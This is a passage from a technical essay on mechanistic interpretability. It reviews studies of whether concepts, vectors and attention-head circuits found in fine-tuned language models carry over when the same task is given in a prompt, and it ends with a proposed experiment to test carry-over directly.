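Locating the changed weights doesn't solve the problem. If many of them were in one attention head, and a function vector drew on the same head, the two methods would identify the same location but not necessarily the same function. For instance, the weight changes might make the head respond more strongly to praise, while under a prompt the head carries the information that the task is to label reviews. The prompted model could also rely heavily on a head whose weights fine-tuning didn't change.

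Panigrahi and colleagues prefer to define skills by weights because activations depend on both the input and many other weights. That dependence is useful for comparing fine-tuned and prompted models, because activations can differ whether a weight or the prompt has changed. Researchers could apply Huang and colleagues' interchange intervention to the same head in a fine-tuned model and in the original model when prompted, and compare how much the label scores change.

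## Whether concepts stay the same when the task moves into the prompt

A concept that researchers find in a fine-tuned model may look different, or be missing, when the original model receives the same task in a prompt. They can check by running the fine-tuned model and the prompted original on the same inputs and comparing the concepts they find in each.

### The same questions, with and without fine-tuning

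Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, made this comparison with 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four answers per question labelled A to D. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, first without examples and then with up to five worked examples in the prompt. They also fine-tuned a copy of each model with LoRA, aiming to match the original's five-example accuracy, and tested the copy without examples. Llama 3 8B, for instance, scored 62.1% without examples, 65.1% with five, and 64.8% after fine-tuning. The prompted and fine-tuned versions therefore have nearly the same accuracy, as well as the same size, architecture and pre-training.

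At every layer, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. They then looked for clusters, regions where many activations lie close together. To estimate how crowded the surroundings of an activation are, they used the distance to its 16th nearest neighbour:

$$\rho_i = \frac{16}{N V_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions and $V_i$ is the volume of a ball around activation $i$ that just reaches that neighbour. A cluster is a peak in this density, together with the activations on its slopes. If the dip between two peaks is so shallow that it could be due to chance, the method merges them. Researchers therefore don't have to fix the number of clusters in advance, whereas Dalvi and colleagues did fix it when they clustered BERT's activations.

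To measure how well the clusters matched the subjects, Doimo and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index. It considers every pair of questions and counts a pair as agreeing if the questions share both a cluster and a subject, or share neither. If $m$ of $n$ pairs agree and chance would produce $e$ agreeing pairs on average, then

$$\text{index} = \frac{m - e}{n - e}$$

A perfect match scores 1 and random clusters score about 0. Suppose there are three law questions and three biology questions, and the clustering puts one of the biology questions with the law questions. Of the 15 pairs, 10 agree. Random clusters of the same sizes would give 7.6, so the index is 2.4/7.4, or 0.32. One misplaced question out of six lowers the score a great deal, which makes the highest values in this table impressive:

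| Model | Subjects, no examples | Subjects, five examples | Answer letters, five examples | Answer letters, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | About 0.25 | 0.82 | Below 0.05 | About 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | About 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | About 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | Below 0.18 | 0.63 | Below 0.05 | About 0.20 |

The subject scores are the highest that each model reached at any layer, and with five examples the peak came early. At layer 4 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, 75 of the 77 clusters drew more than 80% of their questions from a single subject. Related subjects, such as chemistry and physics, also lay near each other. Fine-tuning left the early layers much as they were without examples. It changed the second half of the model, where the activations formed a few large clusters, each dominated by one answer letter.

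The contrast was much weaker in Llama 3 70B, where the letters also formed clear clusters when the prompt included examples. Doimo and colleagues suggest that the two approaches produce more similar activations as models become more accurate. If so, the differences may be smaller in the largest models than in those with 7 or 8 billion parameters. However, only two of the six models were large enough to show this trend.

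### What a single layer can hide

If a researcher clusters the activations of Llama 3 8B only at layer 4, the prompted model appears to organise questions by subject, while the fine-tuned model hardly does. At layer 25, the fine-tuned model appears to organise them by answer, while most of the prompted model's activations fall into one mixed cluster. Clustering works equally well on both models, but at either layer its explanation of one model is false for the other.

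A model may still represent a concept even where its clusters don't match that concept. Doimo and colleagues point out that a straight boundary can separate the answers even when they don't form distinct peaks. A concept vector requires only such a boundary, so vectors might carry over between fine-tuned and prompted models even where clusters don't.

The results also don't show why the clusters differ. The researchers didn't intervene on the activations, so the subject clusters may not affect the model's choice of answer. The clusters may simply come from the examples in the prompt. MMLU provides five examples for each subject, and if the researchers took them from the same subject as the question, a prompt about chemistry contained six chemistry questions instead of one. The last token can draw on all six. Using examples from other subjects would show whether the clusters reflect the question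 or the examples that precede it.

The letter clusters may also be partly due to how the researchers fine-tuned. They trained Llama 3 8B on 1,439 questions until it answered 94.8% of them correctly, 30 points more than on new questions. A model trained this way is probably overconfident, and density peaks tend to sharpen as confidence grows. Less intensive training might have produced weaker clusters at similar accuracy. The overall pattern does not depend on MMLU, however, because Llama 3 8B behaved similarly on about 6,700 questions from other sources.

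### How fine-tuning rearranges concepts

Doimo and colleagues also measured the share of an activation's nearest neighbours that stayed the same after fine-tuning. In Llama 3 8B, this share fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 between layers 13 and 17, so fine-tuning rearranged activations most in the later layers.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in encoders. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, they fine-tuned BERT, XLM-R (a multilingual relative of RoBERTa) and ALBERT (which uses the same weights in every layer) to classify film reviews, detect hate speech, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used Dalvi and colleagues' method to sort word activations into 600 clusters per layer, before and after fine-tuning. They counted two clusters as the same concept if at least 95% of their words matched.

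For film reviews, many clusters in the early layers still had a match, but the overlap shrank from layer to layer and disappeared near the end. Strict matching probably exaggerates the change. A 20-word cluster doesn't count as a match if two of its words differ, and only 52% of BERT's clusters had a match even in the embedding layer, before any attention. The researchers report the same pattern with looser thresholds, so the decline across layers is more reliable than the percentages.

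Training BERT on film reviews also reduced the share of clusters that matched a part of speech, from 17.6% to 11.2% across all layers and to less than 5% in the last layers. When the researchers instead trained BERT to label parts of speech, more than 80% of the final layer's clusters matched one, so the last layers seem to keep the information that is useful for the task.

In the models trained on film reviews, clusters in the later layers became positive or negative, which no cluster had been before training. Durrani and colleagues called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its words came from positive reviews. By this definition, ordinary words such as "film" and "scene" could form a positive cluster if their activations encoded the sentiment of the whole sentence. A positive cluster may therefore show where the model represents its answer rather than which words led to it. However,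 they also report that these clusters can supply trigger words that mislead the classifier, which suggests that at least some of the words affect the label.

Explanations of the last layers are therefore less likely than those of the early layers to remain true after fine-tuning. For example, the cluster of housekeepers and mothers that Dalvi and colleagues found in the final layer of a pre-trained BERT might not remain after the model is fine-tuned to classify sentiment.

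### Instructions, examples and soft prompts

Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, but a prompt can give the model a task in several ways. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these on the base model Llama 3.1 8B: a written instruction, up to 40 labelled examples, and soft prompts (the trained vectors that Wang and colleagues used to find skill neurons). The main task was to decide which of five emotions a sentence expresses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the sentences, and each one also had a topic and an intent, such as sarcasm.

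To measure how clearly the model's activations distinguish the emotions, the researchers projected them at random into fewer and fewer dimensions. They then estimated $D^*$, roughly the number of dimensions at which a linear classifier begins to separate one category from the rest. With $P$ categories, the manifold capacity is

$$\alpha = \frac{P}{D^*}$$

The capacity is 0.25 if five emotions need 20 dimensions and 0.5 if they need only 10. Higher capacity means the categories are easier to separate.

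Examples in the prompt made the emotions easier to separate in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of the sentence being classified. An instruction had little effect there. Even consistently swapped labels, with joyful sentences labeled "Anger", raised the capacity at these tokens about as much as correct labels did. The model seems to benefit from reading similar sentences, whatever their labels.

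At the last token, both kinds of prompt raised the capacity, and examples raised it more than the instruction did. But with five examples or fewer, accuracy was lower than with the instruction. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which ones the prompt contained, while the capacity barely changed. The activations separated the emotions well in each case, but the model's fixed output weights often didn't convert those activations into the right word. So a concept can be clear in a prompted model's activations and still may not determine the answer. This mismatch is likely to be smaller in a fine-tuned BERT, because training adjusts the output layer and the activations together.

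Soft prompts, by contrast, left the early and middle layers almost unchanged at the sentence's tokens and had their effect in later layers, much as fine-tuning did in Doimo and colleagues' experiments. This may help explain why the best skill neurons predicted labels much better with trained soft prompts than with written ones. It also makes it doubtful that evidence from soft prompts applies to the prompts people write.

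Prompts with examples of sorting sentences by topic made the emotions easier to separate in earlier layers but harder in the last ones. A description of how a prompted model represents joy may therefore hold when the task is to identify a sentence's emotion but fail in the last layers when the task is to identify the same sentence's topic.

Capacity measures only how easily a classifier can separate the categories. The direction from anger to joy could reverse between the two settings while the emotions stayed equally separable, and a concept vector fitted in one setting would then give opposite results in the other.

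### A factuality vector on "opposite day"

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found reversals of this kind within a single assistant model, Gemma 3 27B. They presented yes-or-no questions with known answers twice each, once with "Yes" as the assistant's reply and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the reply. They then derived a vector for factuality from a logistic regression that separated factual from non-factual replies.

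They summarised the results with a margin score. If $\phi(q, a^+)$ is the classifier's score for the factual answer to question $q$, and $\phi(q, a^-)$ its score for the other answer, then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big]$$

One example is the question of whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. If the classifier scores "No" at 2 and "Yes" at −1.5, the question adds 3.5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 for "No" and 2 for "Yes", the question subtracts 3, because the classifier now rates the false answer as more factual.

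The first test used a short prompt stating that it was opposite day, followed by two questions with reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, as instructed, and the margin became negative. A vector for truth should not have reversed, because the prompt changed only what the model was supposed to reply. The researchers infer that their vector may have represented the expected answer. In ordinary use, the expected answer is usually the true one, because developers train assistants to be truthful.

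They therefore fitted a second vector on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to pick out the true answer in both cases. The same control would be useful for film reviews. If a vector for praise reverses when the prompt swaps the labels "positive" and "negative", it represents the label the model is about to give, not the praise in the review.

### Factuality over a conversation

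Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, from earlier research, a user discusses consciousness with a model. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After both conversations, the second vector still separated true from false answers to general questions. For questions on the conversation's own topic, the margin became negative. The model's answers changed in the same way (accuracy in per cent):

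| Questions | Empty prompt | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | Not tested | 0 |

Philosophers might dispute the "factual" answer to whether a language model has conscious experiences, but the same reversal occurred in the chakras conversation, where the questions were less debatable.

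One interpretation is that the vector kept its meaning and the researchers mislabelled it. It might represent what the assistant would assert in its current role. Several results fit this. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which one was speaking. The margin changed much less when the assistant had merely written a science-fiction story, even one about a language model becoming conscious. After the chakras conversation, one exchange in which the assistant criticised its earlier replies moved the margin partway back. On either interpretation, the explanation "this direction represents factual statements" is true in a short prompt but false later in the conversation, so it fails to transfer between two prompts even though the model's weights are unchanged.

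The conversations were few and deliberately extreme, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Model size also seems to matter, since the reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and the 4-billion version showed little change. A researcher who tested only the smallest model might have concluded that the vector was stable. Many explanation methods passed their tests on models far smaller than the 4-billion version, so those results are weaker evidence that the methods work on larger ones.

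The vectors described so far came from activations recorded after the reply, too late to influence it. For a steering test, Lampinen and colleagues fitted another vector at the token just before the reply, to predict whether the right answer was "Yes". Adding this vector in an empty prompt made the model more likely to answer "Yes", as intended, but adding it after the chakras conversation made the model less likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras. In the consciousness conversation, its effect stayed roughly the same throughout. A successful steering test in a short prompt, or in one long conversation, is therefore weak evidence of what the same vector will do in another long conversation.

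### Where in the model the direction turns

*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar reversal through the layers. The researchers gave assistant models true and false statements and told them either to be honest or to lie. For each instruction, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones at each layer, then compared the two resulting directions. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the directions were nearly parallel once the activations for true and false statements had separated, began to diverge at around layer 9, and were almost opposite by the later layers. The pattern held across many of the 156 wordings of the instruction to lie.

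The late reversal may reflect the answer the model is about to give. Activations near the output have to encode the next word. A lying model answers "False" to a true statement where an honest model answers "True", so a direction that represents the answer would reverse. This explanation is more likely because Yang and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model followed its instructions. They found the same pattern when a model had to report whether an object was on the left or right from another person's viewpoint, where the required answer also reverses.

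The early agreement is more useful for judging explanations because it shows that one direction can separate true from false statements under two contradictory instructions. This is evidence that an explanation can carry over from one prompt to another in the layers before the directions diverge. But it may not carry over even in early layers. Lampinen and colleagues could first read factuality reliably about a third of the way through Gemma, and at that depth the margins for the conversation's topic had already reversed.

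Yang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of single attention heads in honest runs with their average outputs in lying runs. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the change in the answer, and replacing them also made the directions turn. The researchers conclude that the turning and the lying have a common cause, not that one produces the other.

### Words that acquire new meanings

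A prompt can also give familiar words a new role. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ICLR* by placing words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid and giving Llama 3.1 8B the list of words visited on a random walk across it. The words' ordinary meanings were no help, so the model had to infer which words were neighbours to predict a valid next word.

To see whether the activations came to reflect the grid, the researchers averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and computed the Dirichlet energy:

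$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

$A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. Suppose three words in a row have the one-number activations 0, 5 and 1. Counting each pair of neighbours once, the energy is 25 + 16 = 41. If the activations become 0, 1 and 2, it falls to 2. (It would be zero if all the words had the same activation, but the words remained distinct in this experiment.)

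With a long enough prompt, the energy fell and the arrangement of the activations came to resemble the grid. Shortly after the energy reached its minimum, the model's predictions improved rapidly. In a similar experiment with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as expected of two fruits, but on opposite sides at layer 26, matching their positions in the ring. A concept vector for fruit fitted on plain text might therefore still work in early layers but fail in later ones.

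The old meanings sometimes persisted. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a new order, the two directions in which the activations varied most still showed the usual weekly circle, and the new circle appeared in the next two. Yet the model followed the new order once it had seen enough of the walk. An explanation based on the usual circle would still describe the activations correctly but leave out the structure that mattered for the task. This failure is milder than the reversals in Gemma, but harder to notice because every check on the old concept would succeed.

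A follow-up, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), reports that models often can't flexibly use the representations they form from a prompt. Finding the grid in the activations therefore doesn't show that the model can use it for another purpose.

### What context leaves in place

An instruction can change a model's activations without changing a concept vector, as long as it shifts the activations for all inputs by the same amount. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) for reviews that praise a film and (1, 1) for reviews that criticise it. The vector for praise is the difference, (2, 0). If an instruction adds (0, 4) to both averages, they become (3, 5) and (1, 5), and the difference is still (2, 0). But if the instruction adds (0, 4) to the first and (2, 2) to the second, they become (3, 5) and (3, 3), and the difference is now (0, 2), which is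 perpendicular to the original vector.

When the prompt changes, words' activations move partly together and partly in their own ways. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 single words in a neutral prompt and in five others that drew attention to, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. They measured how far and in which direction each word's activation moved from its position in the neutral prompt. Judging by the reported spread, the shifts typically lay about 38 to 50 degrees from their average direction. Shifts in the same direction would be at 0 degrees, and unrelated directions in such a large space would be close to 90 degrees apart.

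The individual part varied with properties of the word. Words with many close relatives in meaning moved less, and the shifts of concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than those of abstract words. If the same holds for properties such as praise, vectors for concrete concepts may carry over to a new prompt better than vectors for abstract ones.

The shifts were also similar across models. To predict how a word would shift in Llama 3.1 8B, Hu and colleagues averaged the shifts of other words in Llama, giving the most weight to words that had shifted most like it in Qwen 2.5 7B. The predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled weights, and the method also worked for two other models. Hu and colleagues conclude that the relations between concepts are stable, even though context moves each concept differently.

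This is evidence of stability, but it mostly concerns agreement between models given the same prompt. It doesn't show that the relations among concepts in plain text stay the same when an instruction is added. It therefore supports transferring evidence more than transferring explanations, because what researchers learn about a prompt's effect on one base model may help them predict its effect on another. Models with higher MMLU scores agreed more closely with the most capable model tested, so weak models are probably poorer guides. The study covered 23 base models and left out assistant models because further training might have changed their activations, so it can't show whether fine-tuned and prompted models agree.

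To check stability across that further training, a researcher can train a sparse autoencoder on a base model and then use it, unchanged, to reconstruct the activations of the assistant made from that model. A small reconstruction error would show that mostly the same directions serve both models. This would support the transfer of the method and remove the need to train a second autoencoder, but it wouldn't show that each feature still means the same thing. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, researchers who interpret sparse autoencoders usually assume that a feature keeps its meaning throughout a text. A feature for factual statements could help to reconstruct Gemma's activations equally well before and after the chakras conversation, even if it responded to opposite statements about chakras at those two points.

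A crosscoder compares two models more directly. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads the base activation $h_b$ and the assistant activation $h_a$ for the same text and reconstructs both from one set of features $z$:

$$\hat{h}_b = D_b z + c_b, \qquad \hat{h}_a = D_a z + c_a$$

Each feature has one direction in $D_b$ and another in $D_a$. If both are long, the two models share the feature. If the direction in $D_b$ is close to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the assistant. This inference is risky because the sparsity penalty also shrinks weak features. A feature that is weak in the base model but strong in the assistant could lose its direction in $D_b$, and the researcher would then mistake a strengthened concept for a new one.

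Both tests address a change of weights, but in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments only the conversation changed. A closer test for the film reviews would apply one autoencoder to the same reviews twice, once as plain text and once inside the prompt. If the feature for praise responded to the same reviews both times, that would be evidence that its description carries over to the prompt, which reconstruction error can't show.

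## Whether modules keep their function when the task moves into the prompt

An attention head found in both a fine-tuned model and the original model when prompted may have a different function in each. Most of the evidence on whether modules keep their function comes from simpler comparisons of one model before and after further training, or under different prompts.

### Stronger heads in the same places

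Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested how well models track which object is in each of seven boxes. A prompt might begin "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and end "Box F contains the", and the correct next word is "apple". They compared the base model LLaMA 7B with three fine-tuned versions of it: Vicuna, trained on conversations, and Goat and FLoat, both trained on arithmetic.

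To find LLaMA's circuit for the task, they replaced the signal from one head to a later part of the model with the signal from a prompt about other boxes and objects. They scored each connection by the relative change in the probability of the right answer. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, scores −0.25. They worked backwards from the output and dropped the heads that contributed least, which left 72 heads. They then replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages and measured how much accuracy remained (in per cent):

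| Model | Further training | Whole model | The 72 heads only | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | None | 66 | 66 | 100 |
| Vicuna | Conversations | 67 | 65 | 97 |
| Goat | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 | 89 |
| FLoat | Arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 | 88 |

Random sets of 72 heads got almost nothing right. In Goat and FLoat, the original 72 heads alone did better than the whole of LLaMA, so training had made those heads more effective. A new search in these two models found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72, so training had also added heads to the circuit.

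The heads also kept their functions. The researchers tested this by running the model on one prompt while inserting some heads' outputs from another. For example, the first prompt might ask about the first of three boxes, and the second might ask about the third box and list different objects. If the model then names the third object in the first prompt, those heads carry a position, not an object or a box letter. In all four models, two of the circuit's four groups of heads mainly carried positions, and another retrieved the object at that position.

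Finally, Prakash and colleagues copied head outputs from the arithmetic models into LLaMA, running both on the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the fetching heads raised LLaMA to the arithmetic models' full accuracy. But these heads act directly on the output scores, so copying their outputs comes close to copying the answer. Copying the outputs of heads that pass on positions also improved accuracy substantially, which is better evidence of a shared mechanism because LLaMA's own later heads had to use the copied outputs.

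The experiments left the feed-forward blocks in place, so they would not reveal changes there. More importantly, all four models received the object-tracking task in the prompt, and none had been fine-tuned on it. The results suggest that a prompted model's modules can keep their function after training on something else, as when a developer turns a base model into an assistant, but they don't show what happens when a model learns the task through training instead of receiving it in the prompt.

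### A small addition to an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, did train models on the task they tested. They first taught small transformers to count letters in artificial strings, with markers at the start to indicate which letter to count. They then fine-tuned the models to count only b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one. If $f(x)$ is the number of a's, the fine-tuned model would compute

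$$g(f(x)) = f(x) + 1$$

Jain and colleagues call the added step $g$ a wrapper.

To look for one, they took models trained almost entirely on counting a's before fine-tuning, and removed the neurons whose removal most improved that ability. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and lowered performance on b's. Removing neurons can hardly create an ability to count, so the old mechanism must have survived. A linear classifier could also usually still recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers. In this case, fine-tuning seems to have left most existing parts and connections unchanged and added a small new part. A higher learning rate sometimes changed more.

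The researchers found something similar in language models that write simple stories, which they had trained to avoid plot twists. One such model put twists in 12% of its stories, as did a control model that had never learned to write them. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the first model used them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. However, almost all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, and these two could represent nine stories and five. The fine-tuned models' prediction errors also fell much faster than the control's, which is stronger evidence that these models had kept the ability to write twists.

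The counting example also shows that fine-tuning can reuse old parts without using the ones that a prompt would engage, so reuse alone does not establish transfer. The fine-tuned model reuses the existing part that counts a's. But if a user gave the original model the marker for b's, it would have to count b's in some other way or fail.

### When the base model mostly fails

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that earlier studies, such as the one by Prakash and colleagues, chose tasks that the base model could already do. In their own experiments, they fine-tuned models on arithmetic that the base models mostly got wrong. For example, fine-tuning raised Pythia 1.4B's accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 from 18% to about 80%.

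They treated each model as a network whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and whose edges carry one node's output to another. To score an edge, they compared the signal $e$ it carries for one problem with the signal $e'$ for an altered problem, such as one with a minus sign in place of a plus:

$$\text{score} = \left|(e' - e) \cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \nabla L(e_k)\right|$$

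Here $L$ is the model's loss, and $e_1$ to $e_5$ are points on the path between the two signals. The score estimates how much the loss depends on the difference between the signals. The researchers kept the highest-scoring 5% of edges as the circuit and repeated the search at intervals during training.

Fine-tuning added or removed edges at two to three times the rate of nodes, relative to the number of each in the original circuit. The early layers changed little. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes how existing parts connect, and they contrast this with earlier findings that it only adds parts.

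The contrast between changes in nodes and changes in edges is probably less sharp than it appears. If a node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does, edges will usually change more than nodes. A node could lose three of its four edges and still count as unchanged. An edge can also enter the circuit because a signal it already carried became slightly stronger. The method would then count the stronger signal as a new connection.

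When the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, they gave extra trainable weights to the five layers where the edges had changed most. Across five tasks, this gave accuracy 0.5 to 10.5 percentage points higher than giving the extra weights to five random layers. The edge changes therefore help locate the layers where training matters, though they don't show what those layers do.

### Instructions and examples

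Two prompts for the same task can engage different heads even when the weights stay the same. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues' *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared prompts containing ten examples to prompts containing an instruction, such as "Map country names to their capitals". It adapted Todd and colleagues' function vectors, which sum the average outputs of the heads that carry information about the task. To measure a head's effect for instructions, the researchers replaced the instruction with random tokens, text from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task, then inserted the head's average output from prompts with the correct instruction.

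They tested 12 Llama and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 50 simple tasks. For each kind of prompt, they selected the 20 heads with the largest average effects. These are the results for the four models they studied most closely, with the overlap that two random lists of 20 heads would have on average:

| Model | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with instructions | Shared heads | Shared by chance |
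|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 75% | 71% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, assistant | 79% | 83% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 82% | 77% | 4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 85% | 85% | 4 | 0.4 |

In the last row, the weights and accuracy are the same under both kinds of prompt, yet the two top-20 lists share only four heads. That is still about ten times the overlap expected by chance. The lists may also exaggerate the difference, because the effects of instructions are spread more evenly over many heads, so small errors can decide which heads make the top 20.

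Measuring how much the heads on one list matter under the other kind of prompt is more informative. In the 8B assistant, inserting the output of one example head raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 1.5 percentage points in the test with examples, compared with 0.4 points for an instruction head. In the test with instructions, an instruction head raised it by an average of 0.7 points and an example head by 0.2. Heads from the other list therefore had about a quarter of the effect of heads from the matching list, which is still far more than a typical head has. The heads on both lists probably account for some of this.

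Davidson and colleagues conclude that instruction heads are more useful for examples than example heads are for instructions. This is true of all four models in absolute terms, but the order is reversed when the effects are measured relative to the best heads for each kind of prompt. Instruction heads have 16% to 25% of the example heads' effect when the prompt contains examples, while example heads have 28% to 50% of the instruction heads' effect when it contains an instruction. The researchers also built vectors from one list of heads and activations from the other kind of prompt, and those results mostly favour their conclusion. The asymmetry may therefore be real, but its direction depends on the measure.

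If the two function vectors carry different information, adding both should work better than adding one. It did in three of the four models, but not in the 8B base model. However, adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so some of the benefit came just from adding a larger vector.

The shared heads tended to be in later layers, where the two kinds of prompt also produced more similar outputs. So the instructions and examples might lead to a common representation that function vectors don't capture. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also left out sentiment and news classification because the instructions often didn't specify the form of the answer. Their results therefore may not apply to labelling film reviews.

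### Different templates for the same task

Changing only the sentence template of a prompt can also change the circuit, though researchers disagree about how much. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that earlier studies found the same circuit with different templates. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that when GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects, it uses different circuits for different templates, with little overlap between them.

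Averaging may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose one head has an effect of 0.4 on the first template and none on the second, and another head has the opposite pattern. Each has an average effect of 0.2, so a search over mixed prompts could include both in the circuit, even though no single prompt uses both. Since there are endless templates, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task.

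*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) supports a position between these two. It studies how models complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The circuits cluster by the order of the names, but many signals between heads recur across templates. One head in GPT-2 has the same function for both orders but uses different incoming signals. When the receiver's name comes second, the model marks it as the second item in a pair.

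The description "this head finds the receiver" would therefore carry over between the two orders, but an account of how the head does so would not. A short description of what a module does may transfer better than a full circuit diagram, though it also explains less. How often this happens is unclear. According to *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), earlier tests of circuits on altered prompts were often limited, and some comparisons of circuit overlap were mostly qualitative.

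### Reused parts or different ones

None of the studies described here finds modules in both a fine-tuned model and its prompted original, with similar accuracy on the same task, and then tests each set in the other model. Some come close. In the arithmetic experiments of Wang and colleagues, the original model was effectively prompted, because the inputs included instructions such as "Calculate the result of the following arithmetic expression". But it mostly failed where the fine-tuned copy succeeded, so their circuits may differ for that reason rather than because one model was prompted and the other fine-tuned. Doimo and colleagues matched the accuracy of fine-tuned and prompted models but examined clusters of activations, not modules. Ghosh and colleagues compared output probabilities.

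Without a direct test, the best argument for transfer is that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing parts. Experiments by Prakash and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues support this, as does Panigrahi and colleagues' finding that a tiny set of changed weights works only with the rest of the pre-trained model. If a prompt engages the same parts, descriptions of them should carry over. But it may not. Instructions and examples engage partly different heads even within one model, so there may be no single set of prompted modules for a fine-tuned model to share.

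But the evidence from instructions and examples concerns heads that carry information about which task to do. A model fine-tuned only to label film reviews no longer needs to learn its task from the prompt, so it may well lack such heads. It could still detect praise in the same way as the prompted model. Modules that process the review itself seem more likely to carry over, especially in early layers, which fine-tuning changed least in the studies by Doimo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. This is still a guess, because a fine-tuned model could learn a shortcut like the one in the counting experiment.

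### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would compare a base model given a few-shot prompt for film reviews with a copy fine-tuned to the same accuracy, with both answering in the same label words. Each model would run on the bare reviews and on the full prompts. Differences between the two models on the same input would show the effect of the changed weights, and differences within one model between the two inputs would show the effect of the prompt.

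The next step is to locate the modules separately in the fine-tuned copy, using bare reviews, and in the original model, using full prompts. Applying Huang and colleagues' interchange intervention to each head, with a favourable and an unfavourable review, would identify the heads that carry the verdict rather than the task. Repeating the search on two separate halves of the reviews would show how reliable the lists are. If two lists from the same model share only 15 of 20 heads, we should expect lists from different models to share no more than about 15.

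The researcher would then remove each model's modules from the other. If $d_{\text{own}}$ is the drop in accuracy when a model loses its own modules, $d_{\text{other}}$ the drop when it loses those found in the other model, and $d_{\text{random}}$ the drop when it loses a random set of the same size, the carry-over is

$$\frac{d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{random}}}{d_{\text{own}} - d_{\text{random}}}$$

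For drops of 30, 24 and 2 percentage points, the 24-point drop scores (24 − 2)/(30 − 2) = 22/28, or about 0.79. The formula compares each drop only with others in the same model, because the two models' weights and inputs differ. Repeating the removals on another task, such as labelling topics, would show whether the modules matter for sentiment in particular.

Removing a module can't show whether it carries the same information in both models, so the researcher also needs a transplant like that of Prakash and colleagues. The researcher would run the fine-tuned model on a favourable review and copy a module's output into the prompted model while it processes an unfavourable one. If the label changes to "positive", the prompted model can use the signal. The modules should lie well before the output, so that the transplant doesn't just copy the answer. The researcher should also try the transplant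 in the other direction.

If the effect of removal carries over but the transplant fails, the two models probably rely on the same heads but represent the verdict differently. If the transplant works but removal has little effect, the receiving model can use the signal but doesn't depend on that module, perhaps because other heads can replace it.

Running the same tests between two prompts on the original model would give a baseline. Suppose the carry-over between the fine-tuned and prompted models is only 0.3. If carry-over between an instruction and a set of examples is 0.9, moving the task into the prompt changes which modules matter. If it is also 0.3, the modules depend heavily on how the user presents the task, and switching from fine-tuning to prompting reduces carry-over no more than changing the prompt does.
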